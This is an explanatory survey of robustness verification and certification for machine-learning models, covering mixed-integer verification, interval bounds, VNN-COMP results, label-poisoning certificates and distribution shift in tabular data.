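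How a network was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. A second network with the same 4,804 units, trained adversarially, took 136 seconds per image. On average, 546 of its units could be either active or inactive near a given image, compared with 121 in the faster network, which was trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 units. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images, but the network misclassified 73% of unaltered photographs.

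### Binarised networks

In a binarised network, every weight is −1 or 1, and every hidden unit outputs −1 or 1 depending on the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. These networks need little memory and power, which makes them attractive for phones. Suppose a unit has weights 1, 1 and −1, and its three inputs are all 1. The weighted sum is 1, so the unit outputs 1. If the first input flips to −1, the sum falls to −1 and the output flips too. If only the third input flips, the sum rises to 3 and the output stays at 1.

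The output of a binarized neural network changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined and cannot guide an attack. The usual remedy is to compute gradients for a smooth approximation of the network. However, *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) gives an example in which the approximation's outputs behave very differently from the real network's as one input changes.

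A mixed-integer model can describe the real network directly. If $s$ is the sum that enters a unit, $L$ and $U$ are its bounds, and $h$ is 1 when the unit outputs 1 and 0 when it outputs −1, then

$$L(1-h)\ \le\ s\ \le\ U\,h,\qquad h\in\{0,1\}.$$

This model has a weak relaxation, so a solver has to try many cases. In the example, $s=1$, $L=-3$ and $U=3$, so $h$ can be any fraction from 1/3 upwards. This allows outputs between −1/3 and 1, even though no input has changed.

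Khalil and colleagues could solve the full model only for small networks and small changes. In those cases, the optimal attack did better than the gradient attack. For larger networks they developed IProp, which works backwards from the last hidden layer to the input. It starts with outputs of that layer that would cause the desired error, then looks for outputs of the previous layer that produce as many of them as possible, and so on. Each step is still NP-hard, but for networks with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 units, a solver finished each step in a few seconds. IProp finds attacks but can't prove that none exist. Khalil and colleagues say that SAT solvers do better than mixed-integer solvers at answering yes-or-no questions about the robustness of these networks.

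### Tree ensembles

For a single tree, checking which leaves a record can reach is enough. Forests and boosted ensembles add up the results of many trees, and 100 trees with eight leaves each have about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations of leaves. Most of these are impossible, because one record can't satisfy contradictory tests in different trees.

Suppose a tree ensemble gives every person a starting score of 1. One tree adds 2 for people with more than one hospital visit and subtracts 1 for everyone else. Another subtracts 2 for people with more than two visits and adds 1 for everyone else. A positive total means "at risk". A person with two visits scores $1+2+1=4$. If the number of visits can change by one, taking the worst leaf of each tree separately gives $1-1-2=-2$. This wrongly suggests that an attack could succeed, because the first tree reaches its worst leaf at one visit and the second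 at three. The actual score is 1 in both cases, so the prediction stays "at risk".

A mixed-integer model keeps the trees consistent by sharing variables between them. Let $q_1$ be 1 if the person has more than one visit, and $q_2$ be 1 if they have more than two. The score is then

$$1+3q_1-3q_2,\qquad\text{with}\qquad q_2\le q_1,$$

because anyone with more than two visits also has more than one. The condition $q_2\le q_1$ rules out the impossible score of −2, and here it gives the right answer even if $q_1$ and $q_2$ can be fractions. In a larger ensemble, each leaf has its own variable, which can be 1 only if the record passes every test on the path to that leaf, and exactly one leaf per tree is active.

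Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, used a mixed-integer solver to find the nearest record that an ensemble classifies differently. They also developed a faster search that doesn't guarantee finding the nearest one. On a digit recognition task, both boosted trees and random forests were extremely easy to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues then used a form of adversarial training, adding successful attacks to the training data in every round of boosting, and report that this hardened the model without reducing its accuracy. Even if the solver finds every attack exactly, this doesn't prove that the resulting ensemble is the most robust possible.

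### Cheaper proofs with interval bounds

A certificate can use a set that contains every output the network could produce under the permitted changes, but is easier to calculate than the exact set of outputs. If the prediction is right everywhere in that larger set, no permitted change to the record can make it wrong. Interval bound propagation builds such a set by calculating a lower and upper bound for each value the network computes. Jia and colleagues applied it to their lists of permitted words, and Huang and colleagues applied it to typos and synonyms.

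Suppose a review contains the word "best", which may become "better", and a network represents these words by the vectors $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. The smallest box that contains both vectors lets each coordinate run from 1 to 3. A unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1+v_2-3)$, which is 1 for both words. In the box, $v_1+v_2$ runs from 2 to 6, so the interval for the unit's output runs from 0 to 3. If the prediction is right whenever the output exceeds 0.5, both versions of the review are safe, but the interval can't prove it because the box also contains points such as $(1,1)$ that represent neither word.

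Calculating $v_1+v_2-3$ for each listed word before forming the interval avoids this loss, but similar losses occur in every later layer because intervals don't record which values can occur together.

The main advantage is speed. For the text with 35 replaceable words and seven synonyms for each, the method looks up 280 word vectors and passes one set of intervals through the network, instead of checking $4\times10^{31}$ texts. That is fast enough to use during training, where minimising the loss at the worst end of the intervals makes the network keep them narrow. Without such training, certificates that are quick to compute tend to be weak. On the small digit networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the best such certificate guaranteed less than half of the pixel change that the networks could withstand.

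Heuristic attacks and certificates bound the worst case from opposite sides, as explained earlier. Tjeng and colleagues' exact results on digit classifiers show where the truth lies between the two bounds:

| Network and largest change per pixel | Errors found by heuristic attack | True worst-case errors | Errors not ruled out by earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training, 0.1 | 4.1% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
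| Convolutional, certified training, 0.2 | 9.5% | 10.7% | 17.5% |
| Convolutional, certified training, 0.4 | 39.2% | 49.0% | 62.5% |
| Fully connected, adversarial training, 0.1 | 9.0% | 9.7% | 15.4% |
| Fully connected, other certified training, 0.1 | 11.5% | 14.4–30.8% | 34.8% |

Wherever the exact figure is known, the heuristic attack came closer to it than the certificate did. The attack missed more as the permitted change grew, and at 0.4 it failed to find existing attacks on almost one image in ten. The last network has only 500 units, yet the solver ran out of time on many images. About 300 of those units could be either on or off, and the solver could not rule out any of the ten digits in advance as a possible wrong answer.

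### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests verifiers on a common set of problems with fixed time limits. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. It uses a graphics processor to calculate bounds, with straight lines above and below each unit's output instead of plain intervals, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. It solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it solved 3,164 out of 3,373 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The increase doesn't measure progress, because the 2026 competition had more sets of problems.

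Vibecheck, which placed second in 2026, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A deliberately simple program that runs one gradient attack and one round of bounds still solved 1,551.

These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026:

| Problems | Total | Proved safe | Attack found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
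| Malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical formulas written as networks | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Image classifiers chosen for difficulty | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some problems for the image classifier with 138 million parameters change only one pixel. The binarised networks have fewer than two million parameters, but no program proved any of their cases safe. Most of those cases are unsafe, so at most nine could have been proved safe.

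The difficult image classifiers come from a larger experiment with six networks trained to be easy to certify. Of the 60,000 checks, each limited to 1,000 seconds, 5% timed out overall, and 14% timed out for one of the networks.

The sentence problems are the closest to discrete data, but they test altered sentences only indirectly. Their developers generated reworded versions of each sentence, converted each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. An "attack" is any point in the box that the network misclassifies, so the 662 attacks may not correspond to actual sentences. A proof covers a new rewording only if that rewording's numbers also fall inside the box.

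Standard verifiers can nevertheless handle yes-or-no inputs if the network includes a test for them. The networks that encode logical formulas have a second output for this purpose. For an input $x$ between 0 and 1, for example, the expression

$$x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac12\big)$$

is 0 if $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. If the verifier accepts an attack only when the sum of these expressions is zero or less, every input in the attack must be a real yes or no. Five programs solved all or all but one of these problems, which have up to 100 variables.

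A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition usually has no independent way to know the right answer, so it accepts a claim of safety unless another program finds a valid attack. In 2026, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid attack, and α,β-CROWN gave one. On 200 problems about image transformers, one program reported that all were safe, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, but the problems' developers had already removed the cases in which a strong attack succeeded, so we can't tell from the score whether the program was better or faulty. The organisers eventually aim to require proofs that other software can check.

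### Changing the links in a graph

A graph model passes information along links, so one changed link can affect many predictions. Bojchevski and Günnemann's certificates apply to models that spread scores through the network in the way PageRank ranks web pages. Suppose an account's final margin is half its own score plus half the average final margin of the accounts it follows. An account with a score of 2 follows only account A, whose final margin is 3, so its own final margin is $1+1.5=2.5$. If an attacker makes it also follow account B, whose final margin is −5, the average falls to −1 and the account's final margin to 0.5. If the attacker also removes the link to A, the final margin becomes $1-2.5=-1.5$ and the prediction changes. If every account has to follow at least one other and no other links can change, the attacker needs both changes to alter the prediction.

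In a real network, the attacker can also alter the links of A and B, which changes their margins too. The exact worst case can still be found if each account has only its own limit on changes. Lowering one account's margin can never raise another's, so the attacker can improve the choice of links at each account in turn until it reaches the worst case. This argument fails if the limit applies to the whole graph, because each change at one account leaves fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann then solve a relaxation, which still gives valid certificates but may fail to certify some safe predictions.

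### When the training labels are wrong

The attacks discussed so far alter the records given to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the data used to train it. Certifying a prediction then requires knowing how it would change under every permitted set of training labels, each of which leads to a different model.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, found a way to do this for very wide networks, including graph networks. As the layers of a network become infinitely wide, training with a suitable loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that compares a new record with the training examples. For labels of −1 and 1, its score for record $t$ is

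$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tilde y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}.$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the possibly flipped label of training example $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight, between 0 and a constant $C$, that training gives this example. The neural tangent kernel $Q_{ti}$ measures how similarly the network's outputs for $t$ and $i$ respond to changes in its parameters.

Flipping a label changes $\tilde y_i$ and can change all the weights $\alpha$, so the attacker can't simply sort the examples by influence. However, training a support vector machine is a convex problem, and a few equations and inequalities describe its solution completely. Sabanayagam and colleagues add these conditions to the attacker's problem and use yes-or-no variables to express the products and either-or conditions as linear constraints. All of these steps are exact. With 100 labelled examples, the optimisation problem for one prediction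 has 300 yes-or-no variables and 10,000 variables for products.

The certificate is exact for infinitely wide networks. For finite networks, it holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. In the karate club network, a small social network often used for testing, a single wrong label can reduce the accuracy of a standard graph network by 50%. A simplified network without ReLU units was much more robust, but the models ranked differently on other datasets, so this result doesn't show that simpler networks are more robust in general. Sabanayagam and colleagues also certified all test predictions together, since the attacker must use the same set of flipped labels against all of them. For most models, they found a middle range of budgets in which additional flips did hardly any further damage.

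*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) presents a related method for attackers who alter the features of nodes in the training data. The method also uses mixed-integer optimisation and the neural tangent kernel, but it includes a relaxation, so it can fail to certify safe predictions. Neither method covers changes to the graph's links.

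The exact label certificate can handle only a few hundred training examples, according to Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They identify conditions under which a computer can find it in polynomial time. One case is a wide network trained with a regression loss, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. These weights don't depend on the labels, so sorting works again. Suppose a prediction is

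$$p_t=0.5\,y_1+0.3\,y_2-0.2\,y_3+0.1\,y_4$$

and the labels are 1, 1, −1 and 1. The score is 1.1, and the four possible flips would lower it by 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The worst single flip leaves 0.1 and the worst two give −0.5, so the prediction withstands exactly one wrong label.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues use these certificates to improve an older defence, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each wrong label can therefore affect only one classifier. Suppose seven of ten classifiers vote for label A and three for label B, and a tie counts for A. An attacker must switch three votes to change the result. The older guarantee was based on the assumption that one wrong label is enough to switch a vote, so it covered only two wrong labels. If certificates show that switching any classifier's vote takes at least five wrong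 labels, the attacker needs at least 15, and the result is safe against 14. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, ten classifiers certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more wrong labels, for the median image, than 1,000 classifiers under the old assumption. These figures are for infinitely wide networks.

### Training a network exactly

During verification, the weights of a network are fixed numbers. In exact training they become variables, and each weight multiplies the output of an earlier unit, which is also a variable. Such products are not linear. If the earlier unit can output only 0 or 1, there is a way around this. For a weight $w$ between −1 and 1 and an output $h$ of 0 or 1, the conditions

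$$-h\le p\le h,\qquad w-(1-h)\le p\le w+(1-h)$$

force $p$ to equal $wh$. Jannis Kurtz and Bubacarr Bah used networks of this kind in 2021 to write training as a mixed-integer linear problem, with a version that enforces robustness. They tested it on small networks.

The size of the problem depends on the data as well as the network, because every hidden unit needs its own yes-or-no variable for every record. A network with 20 hidden units and 100 of the 20-field forms from earlier would need 2,000 of these variables for the original data. If up to three fields of each form can change, listing every version would take about 152 million variables. Constraint generation would avoid listing them all, but each altered copy of the dataset it adds brings another 2,000 variables, and the solver still has to choose the weights.

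Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, consider an easier task. They start with a trained network with parameters $\hat w$ and look for the smallest change that makes it robust on all the training records it already classifies correctly:

$$\min_{w}\ \|w-\hat w\|_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad f_w(\tilde x)=f_{\hat w}(x)\quad\text{for every such record } x \text{ and every } \tilde x \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x.$$

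Even this is intractable for networks and datasets of a useful size. The larger network in their experiments has more than 100,000 parameters, and for continuous inputs there are infinitely many constraints. They prove that a finite set of altered records would be enough, because a network that classifies a record correctly by a clear margin also classifies everything in a small region around it correctly. But the set may be enormous. If each region is half as wide as the range of permitted changes, covering the changes to one 784-pixel image takes $2^{784}$ regions, or about $10^{236}$.

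In practice, Zhao and Kronqvist therefore use a small given set of successful attacks. They require the network to classify these correctly while keeping its loss on the original data about the same. They solve this problem approximately, using a series of linear constraints. On handwritten digits and colour photographs, this made attacks succeed less often and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images. They measured robustness with attacks, so the results do not guarantee robustness.

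A verifier can provide guarantees for a network that was trained heuristically. For two of the digit networks in the table above, Tjeng and colleagues checked the full set of test images in about ten hours on eight processor cores, roughly as long as it took to train each network on one graphics processor. The check gives each network's exact worst-case accuracy on those images, but it doesn't show whether different weights would have been more robust.

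## Does protection against a modelled worst case hold in practice?

Robust training helps more in practice when the perturbation set closely resembles the changes that occur once the model is in use. Researchers can check this for shifts by testing the model on data from different places, years or institutions. For attacks, they can limit the attacker to records that could really exist, then allow larger changes or a longer search than the defender prepared for.

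### Shifts between real datasets

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in which the test records differ from the training records in a known way. A model that predicts pupils' answers is tested on pupils from new schools, and a model that predicts hospital deaths is tested on patients with a different type of insurance. The standard models were boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Their accuracy fell by 34.5 percentage points for the new schools, but by only 1.3 points when a model that predicts income was tested on another region. The median loss was 5.1 points. The benchmark includes only tasks with a statistically significant loss, so these figures do not show how often a shift reduces accuracy.

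None of the 19 methods compared consistently beat boosted trees on the shifted data. Robust methods tended to narrow the accuracy gap between the original and shifted data, but they did so by getting worse on the original data. For instance, a model whose accuracy falls from 78% to 74% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 85% to 75%, but it is less accurate on both datasets.

This evidence doesn't directly concern the perturbation sets used for trees and logistic regression in the earlier sections. The distributionally robust methods in the comparison give more weight to training records with high losses, or to groups on which the model does badly, without changing any entries. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) points out that such methods cannot supply information about kinds of records absent from the training data. The robustly trained models were also neural networks,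 so comparing them with boosted trees mixes the effect of robust training with the effect of model type.

Later tests include foundation models for tables, which are pretrained on many datasets and then use labelled examples supplied with each new record to make a prediction. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared TabPFN v2 with boosted trees on nine datasets with natural shifts, and the trees remained more accurate. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several foundation models on three of Gardner and colleagues' tasks, and every model did worse on the shifted data.

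A model can also be much less accurate for one group than it is on average. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), boosted trees scored 72.9% on average over five datasets, but 46.0% for the worst group. The best foundation model among the ordinary methods listed scored 73.6% on average and 47.5% for the worst group. If the mix of people shifts towards the worst group, accuracy can fall sharply even though nobody's answers have changed.

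### When the same answers lead to different outcomes

When a model is used in a new place, the mix of people may change, or people with the same features may have different outcomes. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by comparing how well the model predicts outcomes for kinds of people who are common in both places. If the model does worse even for them, the relation between features and label has changed.

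They used census and traffic data and found 169 pairs of training and test populations for which accuracy fell by more than eight points. The changed relation accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of these pairs. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 80%.) They then chose seven cases to represent different kinds of shift:

| Prediction | Trained on | Used on | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to a changed relation |
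|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| High income | Mostly younger people | Mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

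Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially, by resampling, because changes in the mix of people were the main factor in only one of the natural shifts.

A perturbation set that alters only features can miss a change in how those features relate to the outcome, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model predicts high income only from whether a person has a degree. In the training data, 40 of the 50 people with a degree have a high income, as do 10 of the 50 without one. In the new place, each group again has 50 people, but only 15 of those with a degree have a high income, as do 10 of those without one.

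| People classified correctly, out of 100 | Training data | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Predict high income for people with a degree | 80 | 55 |
| Predict low income for everyone | 50 | 75 |
| Predict high income for everyone | 50 | 25 |

Altering the answers about degrees leaves the number of people with a high income at 50. The new place has only 25, so it lies outside the set however large the budget is. With a shared budget of $k$ flips, the first rule still classifies at least $80-k$ people correctly, so robust training keeps it as long as $k$ is below 30. Above 30, the two constant rules guarantee more correct classifications, but they tie at 50, and the training data gives no reason to choose the one that would work in the new place.

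If the number of high incomes stays the same, changing the features can reproduce a changed relation between degrees and income. Suppose 25 people with a degree and 25 without one have a high income in the new place. Moving 15 people with high incomes out of the degree group and 15 with low incomes into it gives this distribution and takes 30 flips. A reworded survey is a shift of this kind, because it changes the answers but not the outcomes. The sets used by Justin and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues therefore suit the problem they were designed for, but not a move from California to Puerto Rico. A Wasserstein ball that assigns a finite distance to label changes can include such a move.

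Gardner and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the cause of the losses. In their tasks, accuracy fell most where the share of each label had changed most, with a correlation of about 0.7, and they found no clear link to changes in the relation. The two results are compatible, because a change in either the mix or the relation can change the share of each label. Several of Gardner and colleagues' splits divide people by a characteristic such as poverty or body weight, which mainly changes the mix, while most of Liu and colleagues' cases compare places. So it remains unclear how common each kind of shift is in general.

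In the seven cases, distributionally robust methods were competitive for Hawaii, Bogotá and older people but did poorly elsewhere, and their results depended heavily on their settings. In 2025, Liu and colleagues extended the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how it was tuned mattered more than the shape or radius of the set.

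### Attackers with prices and rules

A defender can assume more about fraud than about a natural shift, because an attacker has to pay for changes and wants a profit. Kireev and colleagues trained their defences against an enlarged set of records that includes fractional categories, then attacked them with a search over records that could really exist. In a test on card payments, this search could disguise nearly every record from an undefended neural network, and it earned the attacker $125 on average.

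When the defender had judged the attacker's aim correctly, attacks had substantial success only if the attacker spent more than the budget the defender had assumed. But an attacker with a budget of 1,000 still made a high profit against a model trained for a budget of 10.

Misjudging the attacker's aim can be just as serious, since a defence that assumes the same budget for every record can fail against attackers who care about profit. Defences that tied the budget to the attacker's possible gain improved robustness against both these attackers and those with a fixed budget. One, trained against attackers who want to make at least $1 million per home loan, cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

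Kireev and colleagues also compared their defences with a model that ignores every field the attacker can change, so cannot be attacked through them. It was 68.5% accurate on payments, compared with 75.5% for an ordinary model, and 55.6% on home loans, compared with 68.0%. Robust training is worthwhile only if it does better than this model. On data about automated Twitter accounts, ignoring the fields reduced accuracy by 0.2 points, which left no room for a better defence. On payments, training for an attack budget of 30 reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the fields was better.

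These experiments put prices on changes but had no rules linking one field to another. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used an attack that had to obey such rules (for example, a web address cannot be shorter than the host name inside it), but it limited changes by straight-line distance instead of by price. The attack first follows gradients and repairs any broken rules, then runs an evolutionary search on the records where the first step failed.

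The table gives the percentage of records that five types of neural network still classified correctly under attack, before and after adversarial training:

| Network | Credit applications | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 0.0 → 63.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 2.4 → 10.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
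| STG | 53.6 → 12.1 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 50.3 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

The benchmark also covers botnet traffic and malware. On the malware data, all five networks withstood the attack without any defence. Adversarial training raised the score in 18 of the 25 combinations of network and dataset and lowered it in five. It sometimes failed completely, as with TabNet on credit data, which after the training classified none of the relevant records correctly, even without an attack.

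The scores cover only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses. A network that labelled every address as phishing would score 100%, so some of the gains may come from networks assigning inputs to that class more readily. For example, adversarial training raised TabNet's score on unaltered intensive-care records from 79.8% to 98.4%.

Larger changes could remove the protection. When Simonetto and colleagues increased the permitted distance from 0.5 to 5, the score of the adversarially trained TabNet on phishing addresses fell to zero. A version also trained on synthetic records stayed above 40%. The best defences with synthetic records also remained effective when the attack ran for ten times as many steps. On the phishing data, ordinary training with some kinds of synthetic records beat adversarial training without them.

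Attacks that ignored the rules were a poor guide to robustness. For networks with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between scores under these attacks and scores under attacks that obeyed the rules. An evaluator who discards impossible records without searching for valid alternatives also overstates robustness.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran the same attack on two foundation models, which still classified only 8.5% and 10.2% of the credit records correctly. Their defence replaces some of the labelled examples in the model's input with attacked versions, without changing the model's weights. This raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, even though the attacks could change records more (0.5) than the defence was designed for (0.3).

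An adversarially trained STG network reached 81.5% on the same data, but in Simonetto and colleagues' table, adversarial training had reduced that type of network to 12.1%. Since results can differ this much for one type of network on one dataset, a single successful run is weak evidence that a defence is reliable.

### Using past shifts to set the budget

One way to address these failures is to base the set on shifts that have already happened. Before an agency rewords a survey, it could ask some people both versions of each question and use the share of unchanged answers as the probability $\rho$, which determines the penalties for changes. Neither Justin and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested this, because both drew these probabilities at random for their simulations.

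Theory gives some guidance on the size of the set. Suppose a trainer uses a Wasserstein ball $\mathcal{B}(r)$ of radius $r$ around the training distribution, and the data in use follow a distribution $P_{\text{use}}$. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove a bound of the form

$$\text{excess loss in use}\ \le\ L\min_{P\in\mathcal{B}(r)}W(P,P_{\text{use}})\;+\;C(r)\;+\;\text{terms that do not depend on } r.$$

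Here $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with distance, and $C(r)$ is a penalty that grows with the radius. If the shift has size 3, a radius of 2 reduces the distance in the first term from 3 to 1, and a radius of 3 reduces it to zero. Increasing the radius further only adds to the penalty.

Someone who knows how large a shift will be can therefore choose a sensible radius for the ball. For a reworded survey, the direction of the shift may be easier to predict than its size. Li and colleagues compared the ball with robust satisficing, in which the trainer accepts a certain loss on the training data and then minimises how fast the loss can grow as the data shift. In their analysis, the ball is better when only the size of the shift is known, but robust satisficing can be better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. They tested this only in simulations of stock-ordering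 problems.

Another reply is to choose the budget using data from a different period or site. Liu and colleagues tested a favourable version of this for the move from California to Puerto Rico, trying 200 settings for each method. Three ways of choosing among the settings with Californian data, including one based on the worst-off group, gave similar results. Choosing with data from Puerto Rico substantially improved both the distributionally robust methods and the tree ensembles.

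An agency with no data from the new place would have to use data from a third place, which may work less well. Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of methods varied a lot between target states even when the training data stayed the same, so a budget that suits one state may not suit another. For changes over time, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compares ways of setting periods aside for validation, but it covers neural networks for tables in general, not the choice of a robustness budget.

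A trainer can also combine sets. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a set with one radius for changes in the features and another for changes in the relation between features and label. This addresses the gap in the degrees example, but the trainer must choose two radii. The paper presents the set as an illustration of how to plan for uncertainty, not as a new method.

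### Collecting data where the model is used

Data from deployment can reveal changes that nobody thought to include in the modelled set. The journal version of *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a deployed model whose accuracy fell substantially when the features and their relation to the label changed together. Its developers could keep updating it because they still received data from its use, but the paper notes that such data is often unavailable.

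A small amount of well-chosen data may be enough. Liu and colleagues fitted separate income models for California and Puerto Rico, compared their predictions for similar people, and used a small decision tree to describe where the models disagreed most. This was among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones.

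The lack of a language feature in the dataset may have been one cause, since many of these jobs depend on communication and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking. When Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census, the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. They describe this as a heuristic case study, and the same feature brought no significant improvement for South Dakota.
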